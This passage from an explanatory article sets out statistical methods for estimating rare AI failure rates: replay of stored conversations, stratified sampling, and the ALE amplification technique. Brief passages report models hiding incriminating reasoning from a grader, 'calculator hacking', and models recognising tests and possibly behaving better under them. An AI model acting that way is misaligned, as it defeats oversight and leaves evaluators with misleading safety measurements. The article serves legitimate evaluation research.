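Replay solves this problem by giving both models the same conversations. Suppose requests of type i make up a share wᵢ of traffic before an update and vᵢ after it. The old model fails on them with probability pᵢ and the new one with probability qᵢ. A pre-post comparison then measures

Σ vᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ

and replaying the earlier conversations measures

Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ

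Replay runs the old and new models on the same conversations, so a change in the mix of requests cannot be mistaken for an effect of the update. Suppose the old model fails 5 times per 100,000 personal conversations and once per 100,000 others, and the new model fails half as often in both. If the share of personal conversations rises from 35% to 50% between the two periods, the measured failure rate falls from 2.4 to 1.5 per 100,000, a ratio of 0.63. Replay gives a ratio of 0.5 with conversations from either period.

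The update's effect can still vary by season. If the update halves failures only in personal conversations, the true ratio is 0.64 when those conversations make up 35% of traffic and 0.58 when they make up half. An operator that wants to know the effect over a whole year should replay conversations from several times of year, including exam weeks and holidays. It can do this in an afternoon if it has stored the conversations. Williams and colleagues mention that a long sampling window may protect against seasonality, but their analysis suggests that the most recent conversations give better forecasts for the weeks after a release.

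Replay can also make the estimate more precise. If the old model fails in x₀ conversations, the new one in x₁ and both in c, the variance of the log rate ratio is approximately

1/x₀ + 1/x₁ − 2c/(x₀x₁)

Suppose the old and new models are run on the same conversations, and the old one fails in 60 and the new one in 30. The new model's failure rate is then half the old one's. The 95% interval for that ratio is 0.32–0.78 if the models never fail in the same conversation, which is as wide as if each model had served a random half of users. If both fail in 20 of the conversations, the interval narrows to 0.36–0.69. Using the same conversations narrows the interval most when a few difficult requests cause most failures.

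OpenAI used replay in this way for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. The new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, answered the same stored GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two statistically significant changes. Prohibited sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of tests, so ten such tests on identical models would be expected to produce about one false alarm.

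Comparing simulations of two models cancels errors in the test environment that affect both equally. For example, if the environment misses half of each model's failures, the ratio of their failure rates stays the same. An error like the one for calculator hacking cancels only if it is equally large for both models. For GPT-5.5, simulated and actual rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, and most of the differences were within the range expected by chance. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

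### What replay misses

In a replay, a new model adds one reply to a conversation that an old model shaped. The user never sees that reply. If the new model refuses a request and users learn to rephrase it, the replay will not show the failures that follow. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but did not find that this improved their estimates much. This result may not hold for failures that develop over a long conversation.

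Stored conversations also reflect what the old model could do. A new model that handles medical images or runs for hours without supervision will get requests that hardly exist in the old data. The notes that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 carry information between conversations, so a replay of only one conversation would miss their effect.

Tools are harder to reproduce than text. A model that edits files or searches the web depends on the state of systems that have changed since the original conversation, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, drawn from about 120,000 recorded sessions. A grader saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first,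 it picked the simulated one in only 11.6% of cases. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, some of the fall could be because it missed more of Astra's failures.

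Despite these gaps, stored conversations are more realistic than most tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users, so a fix could appear to work in testing but fail in use.

Researchers outside a company can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to judge a single fix.

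### Checking risky conversations more often

Replay does not make failures more common. OpenAI estimates that its method cannot measure those that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling* as an extension, though they did not test it. The operator divides conversations into groups, or strata, checks more of the conversations where failures are likely, and then corrects for having done so:

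failure rate = Σ W · x / n

Here W is a group's share of all traffic, n is the number of its conversations that the operator checks, and x is the number of failures among them.

Suppose the assistant handles 5 million conversations a month and fails in 2 of every 100,000. A simple search for words connected with self-harm, violence and similar topics finds 1% of conversations, which contain 90% of the failures. The operator still checks 500,000 conversations, including all 50,000 that the search found.

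| Group | Share of traffic | Checked | Failures found | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 50,000 | 90 | 1.8 per 100,000 |
| Other | 99% | 450,000 | 1 | 0.2 per 100,000 |

The operator finds 91 failures instead of 10. The corrected estimate is again 2.0 per 100,000. Dividing 91 by 500,000 without the correction would give 18 per 100,000. The standard error falls from 32% of the rate to 14%. Reaching 14% with randomly sampled conversations would require 2.5 million of them.

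If both the old and the new model answer these conversations and the new one halves failures in each group, the expected interval for the rate ratio is about 0.31–0.81, compared with 0.17–1.46 for 500,000 random conversations. The operator can then detect a halving with 80% power from one month of conversations, rather than from five months before the switch to the new model and five months after.

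The estimate is sensitive to failures outside the risky group. Each one raises it by 0.22 per 100,000, eleven times as much as a failure inside the group. Skipping the other group would save the operator 90% of the work, but the operator would never learn if the search had missed a kind of failure. The operator must also group conversations using only the user's side or text that both models share. If it grouped them by the new reply, it would no longer be comparing the two models on the same sample.

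A collection of hard cases is like the risky group, except that its share of traffic is unknown. Nobody knows how many ordinary conversations each of OpenAI's cases represents, so the fall from 73% to 8% on those cases can't be used to calculate a rate in production.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Some failures are rare even when the request stays the same, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and only an unusual choice leads to the failure. Checking more risky requests then helps little. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure more frequent, measure how often it occurs, and estimate the original rate from that measurement.

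The method applies to fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's behaviour. In the main example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand attempts usually produce no failure from either the original or the fine-tuned model, so they cannot show whether the training helped.

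*Amplify.* Before each token, the original model gives every possible next token u a probability p(u) and the fine-tuned model gives it a probability q(u). The method combines them into a new model:

log r(u) = log p(u) + α · [log p(u) − log q(u)] − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the original one. A positive α pushes the model further away from the fine-tuning, which makes the suppressed failure more common.

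A useful value of α is large enough to produce failures to count, but not so large that nearly every reply fails and the rate stops rising. To find one, the method generates replies at many values of α and measures how far their probabilities have shifted from the original model's, which requires no labels. It selects a value just before this shift levels off.

*Estimate.* A grader labels about 1,000 new replies at that point, α*. If a share P* of them fail, the estimated failure rate at another value β is

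P* · e^((β − α*)s)

The slope s is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. The method finds it without a second measurement by calculating how fast the probability of each failing reply grows with α and taking the average.

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 replies (12%) failed at α* = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be 3.2 per 100,000. With a slope of 1.6, it would be 1.8 per 100,000, so a small error in the slope has a large effect over that distance.

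Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts, some of which took tens of thousands of replies, for 41 combinations of model and task. The estimates were within a factor of three of the counts in 37 cases, and typical errors were just under a factor of 1.4. The method worked for failure rates down to a few per 100,000.

The largest errors occurred when the model had to write whole functions, which can fail in several ways. One estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high. The low estimate was for a program that reads files from strangers. Amplification mostly produced code that loaded these files unsafely, but the failures that remained after fine-tuning were different. In the direct count, every failure used a safe loader and mishandled an error message.

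Reweighting the same replies, as in stratified sampling, provides a cross-check. Each failing reply counts in proportion to its probability under the model of interest divided by its probability under the amplified model. This does not require a straight-line fit, but it cannot count failures that the amplified model never writes. In one task it gave an estimate 77 times too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with other ways of producing rare behaviours on demand. They generated a billion replies from a small model to establish the right answers for 21 tasks. No method they tested both used little compute and reproduced the mix of replies in which the behaviour naturally occurs. They did not test ALE.

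Another weakness of ALE is that it can show that fine-tuning reduced failures but never that it made them more common, although the reweighted cross-check can. Both models lie on the same fitted line, one step apart, so the estimated rate ratio is always e^(−s), and the method gives no estimate when s is zero or negative. Errors of up to a factor of three are also too large to confirm that a fix halved the failure rate.

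The evidence so far covers one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code that a program could grade. The method needs the full token probabilities of both models, which companies have for their own models but rarely share. It estimates the failure rate for a given prompt, so an operator who wants the rate in ordinary use would have to multiply that estimate by the share of user prompts that are of that kind, which can vary with the season.

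### Using replay and production data together

Replay can measure seasonal effects, which a production series alone cannot isolate. An operator can keep one old model and have it answer a random sample of each month's conversations, with the same grader and test environment throughout. Since the model never changes, any trend in its failure rate beyond chance must come from the conversations. The operator can use this series as the counterfactual for the model in service, without fitting sine waves or using data from earlier years.

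Production data include the effects of users reacting to the new model. Suppose the operator checks 5 million conversations a month and releases a new model on 1 April. Before the release, it replays the conversations from January to March, and the old model fails 420 times and the new one 210 times, a ratio of 0.5. From April to June, the new model fails 200 times in production, and the old model fails 230 times when it answers the same conversations. The ratio is now 0.87, so most of the expected improvement is missing. Comparing the 200 failures with the earlier 420 would hide this, because the old model also fails less often on the spring conversations.

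To look for the reason, the operator can have the new model answer its own spring conversations again, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. If it fails about 115 times, the test environment differs from production, perhaps because a tool behaves differently. If it fails about 200 times, the environment is probably accurate, and the conversations have changed in a way that makes the fix less effective. Users may have found new ways to phrase requests, or the fix may work less well on the topics people raise in spring.

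Replaying last spring's conversations can help to distinguish these explanations. If the new model also halves failures in those conversations, the season is not the problem, and the operator should look at what users have started doing since the release. A randomised release would also capture users' reactions to the new model, but it takes months to collect enough failures and leaves some users without the fix. The operator can run the replay first and use the result to decide whether withholding the fix is justified.
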